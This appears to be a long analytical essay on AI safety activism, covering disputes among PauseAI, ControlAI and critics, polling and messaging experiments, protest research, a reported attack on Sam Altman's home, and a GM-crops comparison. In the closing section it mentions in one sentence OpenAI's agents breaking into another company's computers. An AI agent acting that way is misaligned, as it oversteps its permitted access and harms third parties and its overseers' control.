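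Some organisers told Leicht that politicians care about votes, whoever paid to mobilise them. Leicht replied that a few thousand activists matter to a politician only as a sign of what millions of others think, and that activists whom somebody has recruited and placed are no longer such a sign. This is a good argument against hidden funding, but a much weaker one against a group like PauseAI, which publishes its aims and whose members are mostly volunteers.

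It also creates a problem for Leicht's own alternative. He recommended narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Unions and artists could have similar groups. If AI safety donors funded several of these because they worried about extinction, the groups would look more like astroturf than a march openly about extinction would.

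Leicht's last objection was to Elmore's example from animal advocacy. He accepted that radicals can help moderates, a claim researchers have tested in other movements, but argued that this happens only when the public can easily tell the two apart. AI safety's researchers, lobbyists and protesters share donors and friends, and few outsiders know the difference between them. A scandal at a protest group could therefore hurt a think tank that had nothing to do with it.

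### Polarisation and co-option

Many people in AI safety fear that their subject will become partisan, as climate change did in the United States. Republicans and Democrats differed fairly little over climate change around 1990 and a great deal twenty years later. Elmore called this kind of polarization the biggest risk of campaigning. In 2023 she imagined Donald Trump saying that he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents then starting to favour faster development just to oppose him.

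She answered that AI would become a partisan issue whether or not the field campaigned, and that a broad coalition was the best protection. The climate comparison partly supports her, because fossil fuel companies that paid to spread doubt and party leaders who took opposite sides helped divide the parties, along with campaigners. The AI industry is already campaigning. Transformer reported in spring 2026 that Leading the Future, a network of election committees backed by investors and AI executives, had raised more than $75 million. Keeping quiet would leave the subject to such well-funded groups. But campaigners' choice of allies matters, because a coalition of unions and climate groups looks left-wing to many Americans, whatever its leaders intend.

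Companies might also adopt a movement's language and empty it of meaning. Elmore thought insiders were more vulnerable to this than protesters, because insiders depend on the companies for salaries and access and come to accept their arguments. Two researchers made similar complaints in a survey of 17 experts that Transformer cites. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said outsiders struggle to trust the field's stated motives when its actions look so much like seeking power. Daniel Filan asked what people would think if worried climate activists had founded the three biggest oil companies.

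Elmore's remedy was a demand too simple to distort, but even "pause" can be co-opted. Da Rui and Fournes note with approval Anthropic's statement that it "would be good for the world to have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Campaigners can usefully quote this to politicians who think a pause is absurd. But Anthropic gave up nothing by writing it, and can now sound sympathetic to a pause while building its next model.

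### Whether to join forces with other discontents

Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence alone and needs allies with power of their own. He told Transformer that worries about jobs, surveillance and data centres are "symptoms" of a problem that AI safety also wants to solve, which is that nobody can hold a small group of investors and executives to account. John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on the risk of extinction, wants the field to "run full speed ahead" towards parents and people who live near data centres. Akshyae Singh, who trains video makers, says that the field leaves out many of the people AI already affects, and that people in India have no reason to trust a solution they had no part in.

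Leicht objects that a movement that campaigns on every issue will drop extinction risk as soon as it has to bargain. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will decide what the law contains. Both expect legislators to serve the best-organised interest, but they disagree about whether AI safety would be one of the leaders of such a coalition or a minor partner.

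PauseAI's leaders take a position in between. Da Rui and Fournes say they keep their distance from general anti-AI feeling, which they find inflammatory and sometimes tinged with violence, and refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence. Yet they want a "broad church", and PauseAI led the London march of February 2026 jointly with Pull the Plug, whose members mostly cared about other issues. The group seems to work with other movements for a day at a time while keeping its own demand.

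That is probably the safest arrangement, because the two sides can separate when their interests diverge. A law that gives each town a veto over data centres would satisfy many of the people Sherman wants to recruit, but it would do little about superintelligence if companies could build somewhere else.

### Whether softening the message misleads politicians

In February 2026 Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan to brief every legislator, accused much of the field of repeatedly inventing respectable alternatives to telling people plainly that AI could kill everyone. He called this pattern "the Spectre". An engineer who is worried about extinction can join a company's safety team, and a policy specialist can join a think tank that hardly ever mentions extinction to politicians. Each choice is defensible, but Alfour argued that together they meant politicians and the public heard about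 the danger ten years late.

Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. Alfour thought the support of more than 100 British lawmakers had proved the experts wrong. In Alfour's view, most politicians need information rather than persuasion, because they already want everyone to stay alive.

One critic replied that signatures were weak evidence, and that the same effort might have done more good by securing money for Britain's AI Security Institute or improving the tests of new models. The critic thought Alfour was wrong to treat people who chose other work as morally compromised without proof that ControlAI's method was clearly better. Alfour answered that honesty is a duty whether or not it works, and that someone who believes in the risk and advises on AI policy should make that belief very clear.

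Both have a point, because they are talking about different things. A civil servant who writes a report on cyberattacks doesn't need to add a personal view about the end of the world. But suppose an adviser privately thinks that AI will probably kill everyone, recommends a reporting rule to a minister, and lets the minister believe that the rule deals with the main problem. Then the adviser has misled the minister about the most important fact in the conversation, even if everything the adviser said was true.

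Another critic directed the charge of dishonesty at ControlAI, which had earlier campaigned against deepfakes (AI-made fakes of real people). The critic suspected that the group had exaggerated the harm because it really wanted to slow AI down. Alfour denied this, saying that most people find sexual deepfakes abhorrent and that the campaign had set out its arguments. Alfour had already listed the campaign among the methods ControlAI no longer used. The criticism still matters for anyone who recruits supporters through concerns about jobs or data centres, since a campaigner who hides a fear of extinction behind a popular complaint is also softening the message.

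A third reader said that information might be enough to get a vague statement signed, but politicians would need persuasion before passing a law that cost companies a lot of money. Alfour replied that the aim was a series of public steps, each harder than the last.

The first critic also checked what five of the signatories were saying about AI and found only one, Ben Lake, speaking about superintelligence. Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, a group that tests AI models. So the one politician in that small sample who spoke out needed both a campaigner to brief him and technical researchers to supply the evidence, which largely fits Elmore's argument.

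### Condemning people who work at AI companies

Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that shaming AI companies would alienate the field's friends. Elmore came to think that some of those friends were the problem. *The moral critic of the AI industry* recounts that when Joe Carlsmith, formerly of Open Philanthropy, announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, she posted one word, "Sellout". On Shapira's podcast episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she extended the criticism to effective altruists in general, to Yudkowsky and to Shapira himself. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she told effective altruists that they should be ashamed of their complicity and that she would stop trying to persuade them.

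Elmore argues that if building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, then helping a company build it is wrong, and that politeness hides this from the people doing it. She also thinks the public is baffled that anyone would help build a dangerous technology in order to protect people from it.

Critics say that her tone drives away people who might help. One, in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, called it juvenile to chant that Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei are "reckless". The same critic had also accused PauseAI of calling company leaders evil, but withdrew the claim when somebody checked the source. One defender answers that an antagonistic tone helps recruit people who care about AI but are tired of effective altruism's culture, which the defender thinks leaves little room to criticise its main assumptions and organisations.

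There is little evidence on donations. One reader of her farewell had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts, but the posts this donor named were reasoned essays, so the gift is not evidence that insults raise money.

The dispute has also divided campaigners. PauseAI has withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, according to the title of the discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. One participant agreed with many of Elmore's moral judgements, given her premises, but thought she relied too much on her own impressions of people's character.

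Harsh criticism of individuals is especially risky for this movement, because its biggest surge of supporters, in September 2026, followed warnings from one man who still worked at Anthropic and another who had just left. Moral pressure might lead more employees to resign and speak out, but nobody has shown whether it does. It could just as easily convince worried employees that campaigners will despise them whatever they say.

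### Threats and violence

Elmore's tone is harsh, but she insists on obeying the law. She expelled Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter from PauseAI because they wanted to break it, and they founded Stop AI in 2024 (Goldman 2026, in *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because it had information that a man from Stop AI wanted to hurt them, according to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Stop AI identified him as Kirchner and said that he had assaulted a member who refused him access to money, and that he had renounced non-violence. The group had expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies. Goldman reported that callers told the police he had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and OpenAI's security team saw no sign that an attack was under way.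 No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

The more serious case came on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors allege that at about four in the morning Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home and set a gate alight. Within an hour he was at OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The attack injured nobody. Police found him with kerosene and a document called "Your Last Warning", which listed the names and purported addresses of AI executives and investors and advocated killing them, according to the Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). He had also written about "our impending extinction" (OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*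 (2026)).

Federal prosecutors charged him with explosives and firearms offences, and San Francisco prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to the state charges. By June the police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf and who they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

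His known links to activist groups are limited. He joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says none of them explicitly called for violence, moderators warned him about one ambiguous message, and he held no role and attended no events. One message, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting when he was told it would.

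Much of this comes from the groups themselves, which have an interest in distancing themselves from him. But PauseAI volunteered some unflattering details, including that a moderator had begun deleting the man's messages before colleagues realised that investigators might want them. There are no reports that he acted for either group.

Both groups condemned the attack, and so did the Future of Life Institute, whose chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" (Future of Life Institute, *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home*, 2026). Many people outside the field cheered. On social media, some compared the attacker to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of an American health insurer. Duffy reported in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Moreno-Gama had himself written about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs"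 in an exchange with podcast hosts.

OpenAI's response was divided. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", but softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longstanding critic of both protest groups, told Goldman that people who keep insisting extinction is imminent should not be surprised when an anxious young follower turns to violence. PauseAI argues instead that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint.

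The case fits neither account well. Moreno-Gama had found two groups that ban violence, and they did not stop him. If his lawyer is right about the psychosis, what he read may also explain much less than Weiss-Blatt suggests. Violence over AI is also not limited to people who fear extinction. Three days earlier, someone fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor and left a note that read "no data centers".

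A group can't stop describing a danger it believes in just because a stranger might react violently, but it can control how it talks. PauseAI US turns away protest signs that show blood or could suggest a threat. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut down the companies' work. The dismissal was sensible, because a spokesman who jokes about arson makes it harder for the public to trust the movement's warnings of catastrophe.

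### The facts in dispute

Alfour's view of honesty and Elmore's view of people who join Anthropic are moral positions that evidence cannot settle. But the two sides also make different predictions, and some of these can be checked.

- **Alignment:** Belrose expected researchers to make AI safe by working on each new model as it appeared, and Elmore expects them to fail unless development stops. A delay is worth far more if Elmore is right.
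- **Other countries:** Campaigners think that enough public pressure could bring the United States and China into a treaty. Their critics expect at most a few national laws, which would move the work elsewhere.
- **Guilt by association:** Leicht predicts that politicians will blame the whole field for its worst members. The attack on Altman's home is a natural test, since researchers could find out whether legislators who had supported safety groups became less willing to meet them afterwards.
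- **Recruits:** Sherman believes that people who arrive angry about data centres will come to care about extinction, and Leicht believes that they will change the movement instead. PauseAI could learn a good deal by using its email tool to see how many people who first wrote about jobs later write about a treaty.
- **Company behaviour:** Alexander expected companies to do more for friends, and Elmore expects them to do more under pressure. Comparing the promises that companies made before and after public campaigns would help, provided that somebody also checked which promises they kept.

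## Evidence from opinion research and earlier movements

Nobody has yet measured whether campaigning on AI changes policy. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, wrote in its Manifund funding proposal *How to mobilize people on AI risk* that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people over AI. The available evidence is indirect and comes from opinion polls, a few experiments on messages, and studies of movements with other goals.

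### Opinion on AI and on a pause

Most people in Britain and the United States are uneasy about AI and want governments to regulate it. The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that 50% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post about campaigning, cites a 2025 Gallup finding that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower AI development. In Britain, 72% told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier, as Transformer reported.

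Whether a pause appears as popular with Americans as PauseAI US believes depends on how the question is worded. In April 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute's letter, YouGov asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and varied the introduction to the question. Support ranged from 58% to 61%, and opposition from 19% to 23%. Elsey and Moss, who ran similar polls for the research group Rethink Priorities, used more neutral wording and found 51% in favour and 25% against. The more neutral wording lowered support by up to ten points, but supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one.

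More recent polls have mostly covered the speed of AI development or superintelligence. In September 2026, the AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 US adults, of whom 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In another poll that month, half of the voters surveyed said AI was moving too fast (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026). Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, asked 1,000 registered voters about AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything. A majority opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026).

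| Date | Answer | Share of Americans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Support a six-month pause on some AI development | 58–61% | YouGov |
| 2023 | Support a pause, neutral wording | 51% | Elsey and Moss |
| Autumn 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever | 64% | Future of Life Institute |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | Labow |
| September 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 50% of voters | Gold |
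| September 2026 | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% of voters | Mousicos |

The word "stop" seems to lose campaigns the most support. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, yet want to slow development rather than stop it. Half of Americans say AI is good for them personally, even though 57% call it bad for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). To many of them, stopping AI probably means losing something they use, whereas a ban on superintelligence would leave them with everything they use now. If so, ControlAI's demand for such a ban is easier to sell than Irreplaceable's "Freeze AI Now".

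None of these majorities has been tested in a real campaign, in which the industry would spend heavily to tell voters that a pause would hand the lead to China. Some of the pollsters, most obviously the Future of Life Institute, also have an interest in the result. And the view that AI is moving too fast is a general complaint that a politician could answer with almost any law.

Democrats and Republicans have begun to differ on some questions about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The parties hardly differed on keeping AI under human control, which eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% of adults said they trusted neither, more than chose either party. AI was therefore still an open issue five weeks before the midterm elections, which is good news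 for anyone who wants to keep it from becoming as partisan as climate change.

### Support without salience

A voter can favour a pause without giving it much thought. Political scientists call the importance people give an issue relative to others its salience, and politicians can safely ignore a popular proposal that has none. In 2023, Elsey and Moss found that Americans favoured regulation and even a pause, but most did not actively worry about AI.

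The gap remained in June 2025, when the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Concern about particular effects of AI was much higher, with 57% worried about jobs and 60% about relationships.

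Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI less as a separate problem than as one of many things that make life more pressured. A later survey in Sweden supports this conclusion. Swedes named war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems in society and expected AI to make both worse (Futurion, 2026). A low rank for "AI" on a list of national problems therefore understates how much people care about its effects. Such rankings can understate concern about other issues too. Few Americans would name Medicare as the country's top problem, but that would not convince many politicians that they could cut it.

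There is little polling on whether AI changes votes. *UK Compass*, a British opinion report, finds that people who favour AI regulation are more likely to vote than people who do not. That is mildly encouraging for campaigners, but these people may be ones who would vote anyway, and they may choose a party because of taxes or hospitals. The November 2026 ballot measures on data centres are better evidence that an issue connected with AI can decide a vote, though the issue was a building near people's homes.

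Extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group in Seismic's polling, Transformer reported. It also ranked last in a poll by a different group more than a year later, in October 2026. In that poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54% of greater inequality and 33% of human extinction, according to ABC News. Democrats (40%) were much more likely than Republicans (24%) to see a high risk of extinction.

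Campaigners who want to lead with concerns about jobs or children often cite rankings like these, but a third of American adults is nearly 90 million people. A movement does not need the average person to put its cause first. PauseAI's British branch wants 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about one British adult in 5,500, and could easily find them among people who share a worry that ranks last in a national poll. The ranking is a bigger problem for the rest of the plan, which needs millions of less committed people to write letters and vote.

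The trend in opinion on loss of control is also unclear. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Seismic found concern had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Seismic's own researchers, describes it as steady at around 60% across various polls. The lower figure may come from a differently worded question, so the apparent drop is not a sound basis for a strategy.

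### Experiments on messages

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a long-standing argument from critics of AI safety that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about catastrophic risks, AI's immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which they still considered more pressing.

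This is good evidence that one person can hold both worries, and it answers a common objection to campaigning on extinction. It is weaker evidence about institutions. A legislative session has a limited number of days, so a bill on extinction could still displace one on deepfakes even if every voter wanted both.

Whether extinction moves people to act is a different question. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

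The method forces people to choose, which stops them from calling everything important. But participants didn't have to act on their choices, and each theme was represented by only three sentences. The mental health messages scored badly largely because of one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Without it, their average rose to zero, meaning people picked the remaining two as best and worst about equally often. A better sentence about extinction might also raise that theme's average. The researchers' focus groups raise doubts about the winner too, because people who feared for their jobs rarely thought of politics and saw retraining as their own responsibility.

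Trippenbach and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for why messages about extinction fail. People push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. The nuclear freeze campaign is an obvious counterexample, since it filled Central Park in 1982 with a message about everybody dying. The researchers answer that people then had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions remembered the Second World War. Their reply is fair, but it suggests that the obstacle is a lack of experience rather than the mention of death. People can gain that experience, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave the public something closer to an example than it had when the researchers ran their test.

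Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action in a March 2026 experiment, described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

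The index seems to set the top theme at 100, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. Still, the study was randomised, its designers fixed the analysis in advance, and its result on extinction matches that of the American test. The two sets of results otherwise have little in common. Jobs led in the United States but came well behind the environment in Britain. The American test had no environmental messages, so the two rankings are not strictly comparable, but a campaign that chose its theme from either one would be taking a risk in the other country.

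The theme that worries people most may not be the one they will act on. Social Change Lab also found that autonomous weapons caused the greatest concern about AI. Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* infers from this that they are the most likely to provoke a protest movement, and Transformer suggested they could catalyze a broader one. The trial gives reason to doubt this, because worry about jobs, a much more familiar fear, did not match willingness to act.

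People who hear the full argument that AI could cause extinction react quite differently from people who read a sentence about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a paper on a book talk at Harvard, reports that the audience's median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it. People who knew least about the subject shifted most, and 96% of those who answered the later survey agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But an audience that starts at 50% is very different from the public. There also appears to have been no comparison group, and people tend to agree with a persuasive speaker just after a talk, whether or not that agreement lasts. The result is therefore more useful for deciding whether to hold long public meetings than for designing placards.

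*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* supports the British trial's findings with real behaviour, comparing the 300 people at the London march of February 2026 with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison is unfair, because marching takes far more time than signing a petition. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in September 2026, within days of a widely reported warning about extinction. No survey experiment could have predicted that, because the change was in who gave the warning and how many newspapers carried it. Most people are probably unmoved by a stranger's sentence about extinction, as the experiments found, but those results are probably a poor guide to how people respond when an Anthropic researcher says it.

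### What protests have changed

Large protests tend to happen where the public already agrees with the protesters, so a link between protests and later votes is weak evidence that the protests changed votes. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and colleagues, used the weather to address this problem. On 15 April 2009, the Tea Party, a conservative American movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the country. Rain reduced attendance in some places, and the paper compared these with places where rain had been equally likely but the day stayed dry. Since chance decided where it rained, later differences between the places were probably due to the rallies.

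Where the weather was good, the movement was stronger afterwards, and more people voted Republican in the 2010 midterm elections. Each additional protester produced well over one additional Republican vote. Members of Congress whose districts had large protests also began to vote more conservatively.

Much of this supports PauseAI's plan to build local groups that show representatives how many voters care. Local Tea Party turnout changed how representatives voted within about 18 months, which would be fast enough even for people who expect advanced AI soon. But the Tea Party had hundreds of thousands of protesters on a single day, a complaint about taxes that people were already paying, and a major party eager to take up its cause. Its supporters in Congress could also act on spending without the agreement of other countries, which an AI treaty would need.

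Nobody can run the same rainfall test on the London marches, because each took place in one city. Irreplaceable's October 2026 walkout, in about 50 cities at once, would suit the method better. But if the crowds elsewhere were as small as San Francisco's two dozen, rain would have kept very few people away.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) also used rainfall, in this case to estimate how violent protest affects voting. It studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests shifted towards the Democrats by 1.6% to 2.5% in presidential elections. After the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, riots were less common where it rained, and Wasow estimates that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election. Those riots took place in over a hundred cities,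 so they are a poor guide to the size of any backlash from one attack on Sam Altman's home. The direction of the effect is still a good reason for campaigners to keep violent people out.

Older successes may make protest look more effective than it is now. According to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth said in April 2025 that the success rate of mass movements had been falling especially fast over the previous ten years because their opponents had become better at defeating them. Chenoweth mostly studies attempts to bring down governments, which resist with police and prisons. A campaign for an AI treaty faces lobbyists instead, and it is not clear that they have become more effective at the same rate.

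Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers the example of the British campaign against slavery. He told Transformer that slavery was "deeply embedded in the economy", yet Parliament abolished it. But the campaigners founded their committee in 1787, and Parliament didn't ban the slave trade until 1807, with full abolition taking about three more decades. Even the first twenty years would be too long for someone who expects dangerous AI within ten. Britain could also prevent a great deal of existing suffering by banning its own trade, even if other countries continued theirs. A ban on superintelligence in one country might achieve nothing, and nobody can yet point to victims of superintelligence.

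Social Change Lab's *AI is on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes civil society's response to AI as small, concentrated in rich countries, and split between work on present harms and work on extinction. It puts civil society's share of global AI funding at less than 0.1%. That share is not very informative, because the total includes company spending on data centres, which far exceeds almost any charity's budget. The point about the split is stronger. Rogers told Transformer that climate groups can use very different tactics because they share one aim, to slow and reverse global heating. AI's critics have no such shared aim, and Rogers wondered whether they could ever find one.

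Social Change Lab's attempt to find successes within AI is less convincing. Its 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence credits activists with using the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man whom facial recognition software misidentified, to force cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. San Francisco's ban was an achievement for local campaigners, but the arrest cannot have caused it, because the city passed the ban in May 2019 and Detroit police did not arrest Williams until January 2020.

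### Radical flanks

Holly Elmore argued in 2023 that radicals make moderates look reasonable. This is one form of what researchers call the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme members help or harm its moderates. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), using two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. When the second group used radical tactics, people supported the moderate group more, because it seemed less radical by contrast. Radical demands on their own did not have this effect.

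Taken literally, this means Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI, but Yudkowsky's call for a willingness to bomb data centres would not make a milder treaty look more attractive, because that is a demand, not a tactic. The experiments also support Elmore on the main point. But participants had just read descriptions that distinguished the two groups, a condition Anton Leicht says AI safety cannot meet. People who have heard only that "AI protesters" blocked a door are unlikely to think better of a different group whose name also suggests stopping AI.

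Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London for days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests for *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a long-established moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group, so something else that week could explain a rise of less than three points.

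Radical tactics usually hurt the groups that use them. In experiments described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme protests made people identify less with the protesters and support their group less, but raised concern about the climate. That tradeoff is reasonable only if other groups are ready to use the concern.

Social Change Lab's favourite example of such a trade-off is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better home insulation. The public disliked its tactics, and the group declared that it had failed. According to Transformer, Social Change Lab nevertheless credits it with massively raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups won real policy changes. The group probably deserves only part of the credit, because gas prices were also rising steeply that autumn and would have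 drawn attention to insulation even without the roadblocks.

Governments can respond to demands for home insulation more easily than to warnings about AI. Ministers who wanted to act on insulation could pay for work that builders already knew how to do, and homes became warmer within months. A government alarmed about superintelligence would have to negotiate with its rivals over a danger that had not yet materialised. Its easiest response would be a smaller measure, such as an audit. A disruptive AI campaign may therefore do more for groups that want modest rules than for groups that want a pause.

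### The campaign against genetically modified crops

European campaigners once stopped a profitable technology, genetically modified (GM) food, before it had visibly hurt anyone. In the mid-1980s most Europeans did not know what genetic modification was, and there were almost no rules for it until 1990. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

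Two events that had little to do with GM food seem to have set this off. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, and in February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. The first GM crops were arriving in Europe at the same time, and newspapers grew more hostile. Campaigners had spent years preparing for such a moment. They had allies in several governments, including Green parties, and a coalition that included farmers, consumer groups and churches.

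Protests against GM crops were small. Some activists dressed as superheroes and occupied the offices of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, and others took their clothes off at the World Food Summit. There seem to have been no marches of tens of thousands. Activists put pressure on supermarkets instead, and between March 1998 and spring 1999 all the major British chains removed GM ingredients from their own products. Several countries had already banned crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new ones, which began a moratorium that lasted into the 2000s.

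AI campaigners can take encouragement from how quickly this happened and how few people it took. It also weakens the argument that PauseAI must first reach an enormous turnout. A few hundred people with a list of supporters, some friendly ministers and a plan for the next scare may achieve more than a crowd ten times as large without them. The September 2026 surge looks like a small version of 1996, although AI campaigners still have far fewer allies in government than the Greens gave the earlier campaigners.

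Other parts of the GM food case do not apply to AI. GM food was barely cheaper than ordinary food, so shoppers lost little by refusing it, and a supermarket could drop it by changing supplier. Many people value what AI does for them, though 42% of the 2,055 British adults in a June 2026 survey said they deliberately limited their use of it, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. But their main reasons were privacy and security. AI companies raising money for the next model can also bear the loss of some customers better than a grocer can.

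The campaign against GM crops is also an awkward model for people who say they only want the public to hear the truth. It won because the technology frightened people, but most scientists now think the approved crops are as safe to eat as any others. A similar campaign over AI could succeed through unjustified fear and produce a law aimed at the wrong danger.

International competition is the largest difference between GM crops and AI. Each European country could block a crop without waiting for a treaty, and those national bans pushed the whole European Union towards strict rules. The bans did not stop the technology elsewhere, and by 2018 American farmers were growing more than 70 million hectares of GM crops, compared with roughly 0.1 million in Europe. The bans still worked for Europeans who wanted to keep GM crops out of their own fields. But if a superintelligence built in California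 could kill people in Paris, a European ban would protect them only if it changed what happened in California. A movement that copied the anti-GM campaign would therefore do best to start in the United States, where a national ban would bind most of the leading companies, though not the Chinese ones.

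## What campaigning on AI has achieved so far

Almost every concession on AI since 2023 has had several possible causes. By the autumn of 2026, campaigners were marching, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers, and many Americans were angry about their electricity bills. To credit a group with a result, it helps to know what the group did beforehand, what else could have produced the result, and whether it resembles what the group asked for. The last is often the best clue, because people who fear extinction and people who oppose a nearby data centre want different things.

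### Politicians in Britain

By February 2026 ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 had backed its statement. The signatories call the risk of extinction a global priority, warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. Hardly anyone else was collecting politicians' names for a statement like this, so ControlAI can take nearly all the credit for the signatures.

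It is less clear how much the signatures matter. One critic counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories, about one in twenty of all MPs. The rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic pointed out that in the same month, 33 MPs had signed a motion about chatbots harming children and adults. The critic concluded that plenty of MPs dislike AI and that a few dozen signatures are easy to get.

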